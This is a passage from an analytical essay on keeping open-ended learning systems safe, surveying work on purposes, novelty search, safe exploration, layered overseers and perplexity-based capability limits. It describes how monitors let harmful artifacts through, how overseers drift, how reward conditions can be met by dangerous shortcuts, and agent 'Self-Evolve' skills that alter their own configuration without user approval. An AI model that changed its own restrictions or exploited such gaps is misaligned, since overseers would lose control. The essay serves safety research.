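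*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) argues that robots of this kind can never be fully aligned with human values, in theory or in practice, so incidents will keep happening however good the methods become. It proposes that designers stop trying to maximise alignment and instead ask under what conditions society could accept the remaining incidents. The robot that visits at night fits this view well, since the user discovers the gap through an incident and can live with it. The proposal is less helpful where people would not accept even one incident.

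### From a sentence to a drive

Few users will want to write utility functions. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, let them describe what they want in ordinary language and use three language models to do the rest. The first asks questions until the user approves its description of the purpose. The second breaks the description down into missions and gives each one a weight. The third writes a drive for each mission, which is a formula for how urgent the mission still is. A drive should reach zero only when the robot has completed the mission. To get a red apple onto the right-hand side of a table, for example, the drive is

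max(0, 0.5 − x)

where x is the apple's position from left to right, and the middle of the table is at 0.5.

The experimenters wrote 15 vague requests, such as "Sort the cylinders on the table", for each of three tasks. They compared the system's descriptions with detailed ones they had written. A picture of the intended result helped, but the descriptions became reliably accurate only when the system could ask questions. It needed an average of 3 rounds of questions with a picture and 4.5 without one, and some conversations without a picture took up to 11 rounds.

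Even then, the drives for the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, failed in 6 of 15 cases. The user had approved every description, so approval doesn't guarantee correct drives. Cerdas-Vargas and her co-workers blame ambiguities that remained in the descriptions. They also noticed that the system produces essentially the same drives each time it processes a clear description, but often produces different ones when the description is ambiguous. The system could therefore process a description several times and ask the user another question if the drives differ.

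That check would not catch a drive that was wrong in the same way every time. The formula for the apple contains only the apple's position, so its value would also fall to zero if the robot squashed the apple on the right-hand side of the table. A person who asks for an apple to be moved probably wouldn't think to say that it should stay in one piece.

The experimenters also tested the complete system on a task in which the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box, pressing a button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials, it consistently finished in three or four steps. The drives clearly guided the robot's behaviour, but a single task is a poor test of whether purposes can guide a robot that keeps inventing new tasks.

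### Choosing what a robot practises

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) describes an experiment that provides a better test. The robot uses an extended version of LEXA, an earlier system that explores by itself. LEXA is rewarded for reaching situations where its internal models predict different outcomes, which is a sign that the situation is new. It also practises recreating scenes from its memory, so that it can later reproduce one that a person shows it.

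Cartoni and colleagues added a spoken purpose, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". A detector lists the objects on the table, a language model selects those relevant to the purpose, and the robot's arm starts near one of them. The robot still earns its reward for novelty, plus two new rewards with the same weight, one for bringing its hand within 15 centimetres of a selected object and one for lifting the object by at least 5 centimetres.

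They tested this in a simulation with a robotic arm, two boxes, and a red, a green and a blue cube. After the robot had explored, they gave it 24 goals as pictures. Six required a particular arm posture, two required reaching a cube, eight pushing one, and eight putting one in a box. Half of the goals with cubes used the blue one and half the green one, so the test could also measure what a robot that had practised with the blue cube had failed to learn about the green one.

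With either purpose, the robot did much better with the relevant cube than LEXA did, and better than a reconstruction of ALAN, a successor to LEXA. It learned to put the cube in a box, which the other two had not started to learn. It also became better at pushing, although it had earned no reward for that. However, it did somewhat worse with the other cube.

These results come from only three training runs per condition, or nine for LEXA. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the purpose from the effect of the extra rewards. A robot rewarded for lifting any of the three cubes might also have learned to use the boxes, and would have been a fairer comparison. Picking out the blue cube when the user has said "blue" is also easy for a language model.

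The method restricts goals only weakly, by design. The red cube stayed on the table, and the robot could still earn a reward for doing something new with it. The purpose changed what the robot practised most but didn't exclude anything. That is reasonable for saving time, which was Cartoni and colleagues' aim, but a robot that must never touch a certain object needs a stronger restriction.

### People as judges

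People sometimes can't say in advance what they are looking for, and the website Picbreeder lets them breed pictures without doing so. The site shows a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor selects the ones they like, and the program produces a new generation from these with random changes. Visitors can publish their results for others to develop further. Woolley and Stanley report that visitors bred a recognisable skull in 74 generations and a butterfly in 90. The two researchers had earlier run the same algorithm automatically with the skull as its explicit objective, and it failed in all 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each.

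The algorithm probably failed for the same reason that the maze robots got stuck in dead ends. The pictures that led to the skull did not look like skulls, so an algorithm that rewarded resemblance discarded them, while visitors kept them because they liked them for other reasons. The comparison is a little unfair, because visitors could be pleased with any attractive picture, but the algorithm had to reproduce a particular one already found. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the interpretation is controversial. Still, the result suggests that if a user names an exact outcome, the robot may return to directed search and its dead ends. Cartoni and colleagues avoided this by naming a kind of object and leaving the tasks open.

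Woolley and Stanley's maze experiment, in which people guided a novelty search, suggests how much human judgement a search needs. They recruited six users who already knew about such algorithms, and each user solved each of two mazes five times. A user looked at the paths of 12 or more robots, selected the promising ones, and chose whether to breed them once, start a burst of novelty search or optimize them towards the exit. On the harder maze, users needed an average of 32 choices and 7,481 robot trials, compared with 33,320 trials for novelty search alone.

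The users had an advantage because they could see the whole maze. To test how much this helped, Woolley and Stanley gave an automatic search a series of waypoints along the correct route and rewarded robots for reaching them. The search still needed 26,954 trials, so the users contributed more than their knowledge of the route. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also notice warning signs that would be hard to put into a formula, such as a robot looping back on itself before continuing in the right direction.

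This kind of guidance takes little time in a maze. Solving the harder maze took an average of 402 seconds, including computing time, or about 13 seconds per choice, and each choice covered about 234 trials. At that rate, a search with a million trials would need about 4,300 choices and 15 hours. But the users were judging a line on a screen, and nobody could judge one of the mathematical papers from OpenAI's October release in 13 seconds. People also get tired, and a typical session of interactive evolution lasts only 10 to 20 generations. Picbreeder dealt with this by sharing the work among many visitors, which is possible only if enough people enjoy it.

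### Models of what people find interesting

*OMNI* uses a language model as a substitute for a human judge, because the model doesn't get tired and has learned from a vast amount of text in which people write about what interests or bores them. The program first estimates which tasks the agent is getting better or worse at. The language model is then given a list of tasks the agent already does well and predicts which others people would find interesting to learn next. If it predicts that people would find a task boring, the program multiplies that task's chance of being chosen next by 0.001.

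Two tests used a fixed set of tasks. The first was in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The experimenters took 15 tasks from the game, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and classed them as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeated an interesting task up to ten times, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. The second test was in BabyAI, a simple world of rooms, balls and boxes, and had 1,364 tasks. The experimenters considered a task learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time. The figures are medians over ten runs.

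| How the program chose tasks | Crafter: tasks learned | Crafter: interesting tasks learned | BabyAI: tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The judge made such a difference because it steered the agent's practice away from boring tasks. If the agent is making equal progress on all 105 tasks that it can learn in Crafter, it spends 90/105, or 86 per cent, of its practice on boring tasks without the judge, and 0.09/15.09, or 0.6 per cent, with it. The agent even learned more of the boring tasks with the judge, presumably because an agent that can reliably collect one piece of wood can soon collect several.

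The language model also did almost as well as an ideal judge that already knew which tasks the experimenters considered interesting. But the experimenters had made the distinction easy. Most people would agree that collecting seven pieces of wood is much like collecting six, and the prompt included examples of how to choose. The model also did well when the boring tasks were combinations of other tasks or the same task in different words. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise repetition, but the experiment didn't test the harder problem of telling which of two unfamiliar discoveries matters more.

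*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. One language model proposes a task in words, and another writes code for a simulated world, a reward and a rule for when the attempt ends. A third model compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. The agent then trains on the remaining tasks, and its successes and failures go into an archive that helps generate the next proposals. In principle, the method could produce any task that a computer can simulate, although the first version used only one physics simulator and mainly a small robot that could drive, turn and jump.

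### When the judge is wrong

Replacing human judgement with a model is risky because the two can differ. *OMNI* makes a similar point about hand-written measures of interest, which tend to produce results that score well without being interesting. A novelty score, for instance, can reward endless trivial variations. A language model's judgement is also a measure, so a search that optimizes for it could find its weaknesses, although the hope is that it is too rich to exploit in this way.

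*OMNI* creates little pressure of this kind, because it does not reward the agent for the judge's approval. The system of Faldor and colleagues creates more, because it keeps generating proposals until one passes. Suppose that the judge passes 95 per cent of interesting tasks and 5 per cent of dull ones. If half of 2,000 proposals are dull, 950 interesting tasks and 50 dull ones pass, so 5 per cent of the accepted tasks are dull. If 1,900 of the proposals are dull, 95 of each kind pass, so half of the accepted tasks are dull. The judge is as accurate as before, but its results are worse because interesting proposals are rarer, which could easily happen late in a long search. Training the proposer to get its tasks accepted would also reward it for finding dull tasks that the judge mistakes for interesting ones.

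A model can also make mistakes when it translates a task into code. In a third test, set in a simulated kitchen, *OMNI* had GPT-4 propose tasks and the conditions for success. One task was to slice a potato with a knife. The conditions required the agent to see the potato, then see the knife, and then for the potato to be in slices, but they did not require the agent to use the knife. This hardly matters in a simulation, but a similar gap in a real kitchen could let a robot earn its reward by a much more dangerous method.

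### Interesting, relevant and dangerous

Even a judge that predicted human interest perfectly would recommend some harmful methods. People are interested in poisons, explosives and ways to break into banks, and a new method in any of these areas would be novel and, to some people, worthwhile. *OMNI* and its successor do not claim otherwise. *OMNI* makes its hopes for more powerful AI conditional on solving safety problems, and Faldor and colleagues mention risks unique to open-ended algorithms.

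Designers could ask the language model to judge danger as well as interest, which would probably catch the obvious cases. They would also have to change how tasks are weighted. Multiplying a boring task's weight by 0.001 is fine, because practising it occasionally does no harm. But if a dangerous task's weight were reduced by the same factor, an agent choosing between it and 15 equally promising ordinary tasks would still practise it about once in every 15,000 choices.

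Purposes have a similar weakness, because a robot that faithfully serves its user's purposes will also serve bad ones. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues let the user decide when the system has understood a purpose correctly. They describe a standard reply for purposes the robot cannot achieve, but none for purposes it should refuse. Baldassarre and colleagues handle this better by letting a designer build in needs that take priority over every mission. A robot could then refuse to hurt someone even if its owner wanted it to.

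A good purpose can also lead to trouble, because the robot has to learn skills to fulfil it. Baldassarre and colleagues count this learning as a benefit of autonomy, and give the example of a robot that learns to open doors to get around the house. That robot could also leave the front door open while a toddler is playing in the hall. The designer could add a need to keep the front door shut, with priority over every visit, but this would be a fixed restriction that somebody would have to think of before the robot learned to open doors.

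## Proposals for restrictions and oversight that change with the system

Some researchers conclude that designers should expect to miss some of the rules a system will need, and should revise its restrictions as its abilities grow. For example, a robot that learns to open doors may need a rule about the front door that nobody thought to write. Sheth and colleagues give the most detailed version of this view. Since a safety certificate can go out of date, they want designers to keep updating the limits on what a system may explore, the training that shapes its values and the overseers that watch it. They present these ideas as directions for research and don't claim that any is a complete solution.

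### Staying close to safe behaviour

One of their proposals confines exploration to a small neighbourhood around behaviour that people already know to be safe. If K is the set of known safe behaviours and d measures how different two behaviours are, the system may try a new behaviour x only if

d(x, k) ≤ ε for some k in K

The search would still look for novelty, but it would also have to score candidates on how close they are to danger. In a simple world, designers can define the danger exactly. For text or other complex artifacts, Sheth and colleagues suggest that a language model could estimate both novelty and risk.

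A related proposal limits how much novelty or complexity the system may add from one artifact to the next. A system that writes software, for example, might be allowed to change at most 200 lines between reviews. The limit is meant to keep the artifacts simple enough for their overseers to follow.

Whether these rules set a boundary depends on what is later added to K. Suppose a behaviour counts as safe once the system has tried it without an accident, and each step may move up to 0.1 from the last accepted artifact. If everything more than 3.0 from the start is dangerous, the system can enter the dangerous region on step 31 without breaking the rule. A neighbourhood that moves with the system limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the start.

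A system that moved randomly back and forth along a line would typically end up only about 0.1 × √50, or 0.7, from the start. But rewarding an open-ended search for differing from everything it has done before favors continued movement in the same direction, so the larger figure is the one to plan for.

Reviewers can drift in the same way. Someone who notices only differences greater than 0.15 would approve all 50 steps if they compared each artifact with its predecessor, but would notice the change at step 2 if they compared it with the original. Keeping the original for comparison is therefore easy and useful, although after enough legitimate growth everything will look different from it. Designers could also set a total budget, such as never moving more than 2.0 from the start. That would set a real boundary, but it would be a fixed restriction, and somebody would have to decide when to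 raise it.

### Expanding only on evidence

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to expand the set of choices treated as safe without changing the standard for safety. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, can be used to choose how electrodes in a patient's spine should stimulate the nerves during rehabilitation. Doctors want to find the most helpful pattern without trying a painful one. Each choice x has an unknown score f(x), and every choice the algorithm tries must score at least a fixed threshold h.

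SafeOpt starts from a seed set of choices that people already know to be safe. After each trial it updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar choices tend to have similar scores. The model gives a range for each choice that very probably contains the true score. Let ℓ(x) be the bottom of that range, and L the fastest that the score can change with distance. A new choice x′ joins the safe set only if some safe choice x satisfies

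ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The algorithm takes a pessimistic estimate for a known choice, subtracts the largest possible drop between that choice and the new one, and checks that the result still meets the threshold.

Suppose the choices lie 0.1 apart on a line, with h = 1, L = 4 and the seed at 0. Tests at the seed give a lower bound of 1.8 on the score. The score can't fall below 1 within (1.8 − 1)/4 = 0.2 of the seed, so the choices at 0.1 and 0.2 can be certified safe. If tests at 0.2 give a lower bound of 1.4, the safe region extends by another 0.1, to 0.3. If the true score at 0.3 is 1.2, no amount of testing can certify anything beyond 0.35, and the expansion ends. The permitted steps shorten as the score nears the threshold, whereas a moving neighbourhood allows steps of 0.1 even when they lead to unsafe choices.

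The expansion stops at 0.3 even if the choice at 0.4 is harmless and the best choice is at 0.9. Sui and colleagues define the reachable set as everything that a learner could certify as safe starting from the seed, given how precisely it can measure. They prove that SafeOpt finds a nearly optimal choice within that set, but that choice may be much worse than the best one overall.

They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tries an unsafe choice, however long it runs. A small constant chance of failure on every trial would rule out such a guarantee, so SafeOpt multiplies the width of its ranges by a factor that grows with the number of trials, which means the same data give wider ranges later in the run.

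The proof assumes, among other things, that the seed is safe and that the designers know how quickly the score can change. If they set L to 2 in the example when the real value is 4, the algorithm will approve the choice at 0.4 as soon as it has tested the seed. But if the true score is 1.9 at the seed, it could be as low as 0.3 at that choice, far below the threshold. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most such methods for depending on this extra setting, and proposes working directly from the statistical model. Designers then have one less number to get wrong, but they still have to trust the model.

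SafeOpt also assumes that trying one choice doesn't change the situation in which it makes the next. An open-ended agent violates this assumption whenever it learns something that changes what its actions can do. For example, practising beside a closed door may be safe for a robot until it learns to turn the handle. SafeOpt never removes a choice from its safe set, so it would still treat that spot as safe afterwards. In practice, methods of this kind also work only with up to about 10 or 20 adjustable quantities, too few to describe most of what an open-ended agent could invent.

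SafeOpt keeps its safety threshold fixed and only adds to the list of choices known to meet it. Designers do the same when they permit a system to do more because it has passed more tests. If they instead lower the threshold because the system has become more capable, they are changing what counts as safe, and no test result can justify that by itself.

### Values and overseers that keep learning

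Developers usually train a system to behave well before they release it. Sheth and colleagues propose continual alignment, in which the training signal changes as the system meets new situations. Existing methods can change the weight of different rewards or respond to shifts in human feedback. But researchers designed them for bounded tasks, and an open-ended system needs a signal that works for kinds of artifact nobody has judged before.

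The signal usually comes from human judgement, which the system may influence. Sheth and colleagues themselves warn of a feedback loop in which people's preferences adapt to what machines produce. Suppose that users object to 30 per cent of a system's proposals in its first year and 10 per cent in its second. The drop could mean either that the system has moved closer to their values or that they have got used to it.

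People also can't examine everything a fast system produces, so Sheth and colleagues propose arranging overseers in layers. A monitor that is cheap to run screens every artifact and passes doubtful ones to a more capable overseer. If the monitor passes on 2 per cent of 10,000 artifacts, the second overseer has only 200 to check. But if the monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful artifacts, the other 5 per cent get through however good the second overseer is, because it never sees them.

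The most ambitious proposal is for overseers that evolve alongside the system and may be open-ended themselves. They would learn to assess new classes of artifact and adjust how much uncertainty they tolerate. This is the only part of the programme that could plausibly keep up with a system much faster than people.

It also repeats the original problem, because an overseer that keeps changing may stop pursuing the right goals. A second overseer could watch the first, but it would need an overseer too, and Sheth and colleagues don't explain what would end this chain. Rewarding the overseer for agreeing with people works only on questions people can judge, and rewarding it for catching failures works only for failures that somebody eventually notices.

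The chain can end where checking is much easier than inventing. For example, an ordinary program could check OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and nobody has to worry about that program's values. Few dangers have such a checker. For the rest, designers could at least give the overseer fewer powers than the system, so that it can block an artifact but can't produce one or act in the world. An overseer that went wrong could still let something dangerous through or obstruct useful work, but it would not be a second source of dangerous inventions.

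### Safety that improves through failure

Hughes and colleagues expect some failures to get past any overseer. The growth of knowledge is unpredictable, so the problems it causes may be unavoidable, but people may be able to solve them once they appear. They therefore want safety to be "anti-fragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that get stronger when something goes wrong. This would require ways to understand and monitor new risks and coordinate a quick response.

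Suppose a system can fail in 20 different ways, and each artifact has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering each one. Over 10,000 artifacts, people should expect 20 × 10 = 200 failures if they repair nothing. If they permanently repair each fault the first time it appears, they will see at most 20.

But repairing a fault doesn't prevent its first occurrence. The chance that a particular fault appears at least once in those 10,000 artifacts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. If one of the 20 faults is catastrophic, the catastrophe will almost certainly happen once. The system may also develop new faults as it grows, in which case the total has no upper limit.

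People also have to find a fault's cause to repair it, and Sheth and colleagues expect this to be difficult. An open-ended run is hard to reproduce, and changing one early condition to test whether it caused the failure may change everything that follows. Investigators might then write a rule against the visible symptom and leave the cause in place. Learning from failure therefore suits frequent, modest failures that leave clear records, but it is a poor policy for the failures people worry about most.

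### Fixed rules and the power to change the others

Even the advocates of revision want to keep some rules fixed. Sheth and colleagues say there may be principles a system should never violate, whatever it discovers. They accept that such rules can't describe every kind of unsafe behaviour, but think the rules could still prevent some kinds. The rules could be fairly general, because a language model could reason about whether a new action complies with them.

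Rules about revision seem the best candidates for this core, because a system that can approve changes to its own restrictions can change or remove any of them. Sheth and colleagues report that the software already available for OpenClaw agents includes "Self-Evolve" skills, which let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user. A fixed rule that no agent may approve its own revisions would prohibit these skills, and it would not need rewriting each time the agent learned something new.

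Someone else must then approve any revision. The developer knows the system best but may lose money by refusing. An outside evaluator has less reason to approve, but depends on the developer for access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes a study by METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic did not let METR assess how much computing power it spent on making models more capable compared with making them safer. It also kept some of its own estimates of progress out of the public report. An evaluator working under these limits can give useful evidence, but not the independent approval that a revision would need.

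### Limits on ability

Changing limits can also apply to how capable a system may become, whatever its goals. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could rise over time, but a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

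This limit applies whatever the system's goals are, so a system below it could still adopt a forbidden goal. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the reason for wanting both this limit and restrictions on goals: even perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". The two can also support each other. If growth has to wait for better safeguards, the people who revise the restrictions on goals have a chance to keep up.

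A limit on ability needs a way to measure it. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For n pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, the loss is

loss = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(pieceᵢ | earlier pieces)

and the perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. The model went from being as uncertain as if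 it had 2.7 equally likely options for each piece to having only 2.1.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures and a reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Developers can change a model's loss by altering how they train the model or format the test. And a cap on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

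Some of the figures collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) clearly support the first objection. The last column is Anthropic's own index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that banned any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which was 12 points more capable.

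*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite. It would pass every limit even though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies are also difficult to compare currently because each measures loss on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make a shared test fairly easily.

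Larsen and colleagues are more worried that, while a limit is in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Suppose that ability normally grows by one unit a month and that a limit stops this growth for six months. If the limit then disappears overnight, the stored discoveries might produce several units of growth in a month, overwhelming overseers who could just cope with one. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into better pretraining methods. They still favour a cap on perplexity, even by itself, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and companies could improve the standard later.

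That seems right, but Altman and Brockman have not yet proposed a limit specific enough for anyone to violate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that their essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The essay says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, calls the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair unless companies agree on a numerical threshold and on who will judge whether it has been crossed.

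### When revision comes too late

Without an enforced limit on growth, restrictions have to be revised faster than the system's abilities outgrow them. Kahn reports METR's estimate that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, probably mainly because of AI, with a plausible range from 30 per cent faster to three times as fast. At double the pace, a 14-day safety review spans as much research progress as 28 days did before. Across the plausible range, the equivalent is 18 to 42 days.

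Competition limits how much companies are willing to slow themselves down. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for 60 days, acknowledged that the new period is much shorter.

OpenClaw shows how quickly a review backlog can form even with ordinary software. According to Sheth and colleagues, it reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, and its public registry of agent skills grew to over 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. If all those skills arrived in the first 60 days, reviewers would have had to check about 90 a day to keep up, including what each could do in combination with the others.

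Revising a restriction late can still be worthwhile if people can reverse the damage, for example by restoring deleted emails from a copy or returning an agent to last week's configuration. But if a system has published the recipe for a dangerous virus, a new rule can only prevent later publications. To prevent irreversible harm, the restriction has to work before the system acts. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a system in a sandbox, limiting its actions in the real world and using other AI systems to simulate where its discoveries might lead. The simulations could give people time to revise a rule before anyone gets hurt, but only if they represent the danger correctly. This is hardest when a discovery is unlike anything the simulator's designers have seen.

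## Does a restricted space run out of new things to learn?

A fixed restriction doesn't need revising, but the system may learn more slowly or eventually stop learning. A restricted space could logically contain endless new things to learn, and searches that reject candidates below a set standard have found many new things within that limit. Neither fact shows how long a system's abilities will keep growing. The best evidence comes from systems that trained for days or weeks in artificial worlds that their designers had limited for reasons unrelated to safety.

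### A program that invents its own obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents problems while it learns to solve them. The problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, which earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A run starts with one flat course and one untrained neural network to control the walker. POET then repeats three steps.

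It makes new courses by randomly altering existing ones whose own walkers already score at least 200 points. It tests a walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it prefers the courses that differ most from earlier ones. When the population is full, it moves the oldest course to an archive.

POET also trains every walker on its own course. Finally, it tests walkers on each other's courses, and if a walker from another course does better than the current one, a copy of it takes over.

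POET produced courses that ordinary training could not solve. Wang and colleagues took three of them, with wide gaps, rough hills and high stumps, and trained new walkers on each from scratch. The new walkers' best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's own walkers had passed the 230 points needed for a solution. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid falling.

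POET described each course with a few numbers: the height of the stumps, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. Each number had a maximum, and no other kind of obstacle could appear. Roughness could take any value up to 10, so in a sense there were infinitely many courses, but a walker has little to learn from ground that is very slightly rougher than before.

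### A richer terrain

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The first landscapes are flat or sloping, but random changes can add nodes and connections to the network, so later landscapes can become as intricate as the network allows.

The program then needed a new way to tell whether two courses were different. Enhanced POET runs its past and present walkers on each course and ranks them, with ranks scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If rᵢ(E) is the rank of walker i on course E, the distance between courses E and F is

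d(E, F) = √( Σᵢ (rᵢ(E) − rᵢ(F))² )

Suppose there are three walkers, and one of them walks with a leg raised. This wastes energy on flat ground, so it comes last there, but first among high stumps. If the stumps reverse the order of all three, the distance between the two courses is √(1 + 0 + 1), or about 1.41. If a new course leaves the order unchanged, the distance is zero, however different it looks.

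The researchers measured progress by counting the novel courses that each run created and later solved. A course counted only if it was neither too hard nor too easy when judged against every walker the run had produced so far.

They ran each version five times, for up to 60,000 rounds. With the old terrain, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. With the new terrain, it rose almost in a straight line to the end, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because this walker could physically cross only so many courses.

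The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, since the new version also had the new measure of difference and a stricter rule for replacing walkers. But the researchers tested both changes separately on the old terrain. The new measure needed 82 per cent more computation to produce courses of the same variety and difficulty, and the new rule needed 20 per cent less. The encoding is therefore the most likely reason for the longer growth.

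The new terrain is still a fixed space. Every horizontal position has exactly one ground height, so a course can never contain a cave or an overhang. The walker's body also never changes. Even so, growth lasted at least three times as long as in the old space, so how soon a fixed space runs out evidently depends heavily on what it contains.

### Twenty-five billion tasks

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained a much larger agent, AdA, in a three-dimensional simulated world called XLand. Each task combines a landscape with a game. The game has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment to find them.

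AdA's training concentrated on tasks at the edge of its ability, much as POET's does. On 30 new hand-designed tasks, AdA then improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players.

The 25 billion task variants that Hughes and colleagues report made up the training pool, which combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. XLand's rules allow at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, so the pool held at most about one in 4 × 10²⁹ of them.

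Hughes and colleagues also report that AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the network, and think that with ten times the computing power AdA would almost certainly stop being open-ended. But the 2023 paper reports that AdA had still not converged when training ended after about five weeks, including one for a smaller "teacher" network. In a separate comparison of network sizes, improvement had slowed for every size. A plateau is therefore a reasonable forecast, but nobody has observed AdA reach one.

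There is some evidence for both suspected causes. Bauer and colleagues trained identical agents on either a pool of 200 million tasks or the pool of 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on unseen tasks, and the gain was bigger for the larger of two networks. Scores also rose with network size, from 6 million to 265 million parameters in the main component, but this depended on help from the teacher. Without it, the largest network did worse than one less than a tenth of its size.

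These experiments measured each agent's performance after a fixed amount of training. They didn't continue until the agents stopped improving, so the claim that bigger networks and pools make growth last longer is an inference. It is plausible, and it agrees with what happened when POET got a richer terrain.

One of AdA's failures bears more directly on restrictions. AdA could not complete a hand-designed task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though humans could. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA still handled most of the other hand-designed tasks, so if tool use had been the dangerous ability, this would have been an excellent result. But a single unplanned gap is weak evidence, and nobody knows what else AdA might have learned if it had known how to use tools.

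### Long runs with language models

A language model starts with far more knowledge than a walker or AdA, so its growth might last longer, but there is little evidence yet. According to *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), most methods for getting new ideas from language models assume a fixed objective and a closed set of tasks. Such work normally ends when the task is finished.

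*TerraLingua* (2026) describes one of the longer experiments without a set task. Twenty agents start on a grid where they must find food. They can move, talk, share or steal energy, have offspring and write notes, and each dies after 100 steps at most. Other agents can read and change the notes, which can outlast the agents that wrote them. A run lasts 3,000 steps or until all the agents are dead. The figures are averages over five runs.

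| Condition | Length of run (steps) | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| The same, with plenty of food | 419 | 3.70 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.29 |

The creative agents wrote a great deal but neglected to eat or reproduce. The last row, where agents couldn't read notes, is the closest to a restriction. These populations survived longest, perhaps because the agents had less to think about, but each agent wrote 38 per cent fewer notes than in the standard version. The agents were also the most aggressive and less inclined to help one another. A restriction can therefore worsen behaviour it was never meant to affect.

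But the number of notes is weak evidence of ability. Late in one run, some agents ordered everyone to report to a "command hub", others responded with manifestos for freedom, and about a hundred steps later an agent was issuing orders again. Each note was new, but the society may have been repeating the same conflict. The language model behind the agents also stayed the same throughout, so anything they learned had to be stored in their notes or short memories.

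Other measures have a similar weakness. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a simulation by how different it looks from its own past, so a simulation could score well without gaining new abilities. A model proposes each new target based only on the previous one, which produces a wide variety of patterns but may prevent them from building on each other.

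### What a ban would take away

POET's old terrain contained only a few kinds of obstacle. A safety restriction would do nearly the opposite, excluding some kinds of goal and allowing the rest. A model from Zhu and Van Roy shows that these two kinds of restriction can have very different effects on growth.

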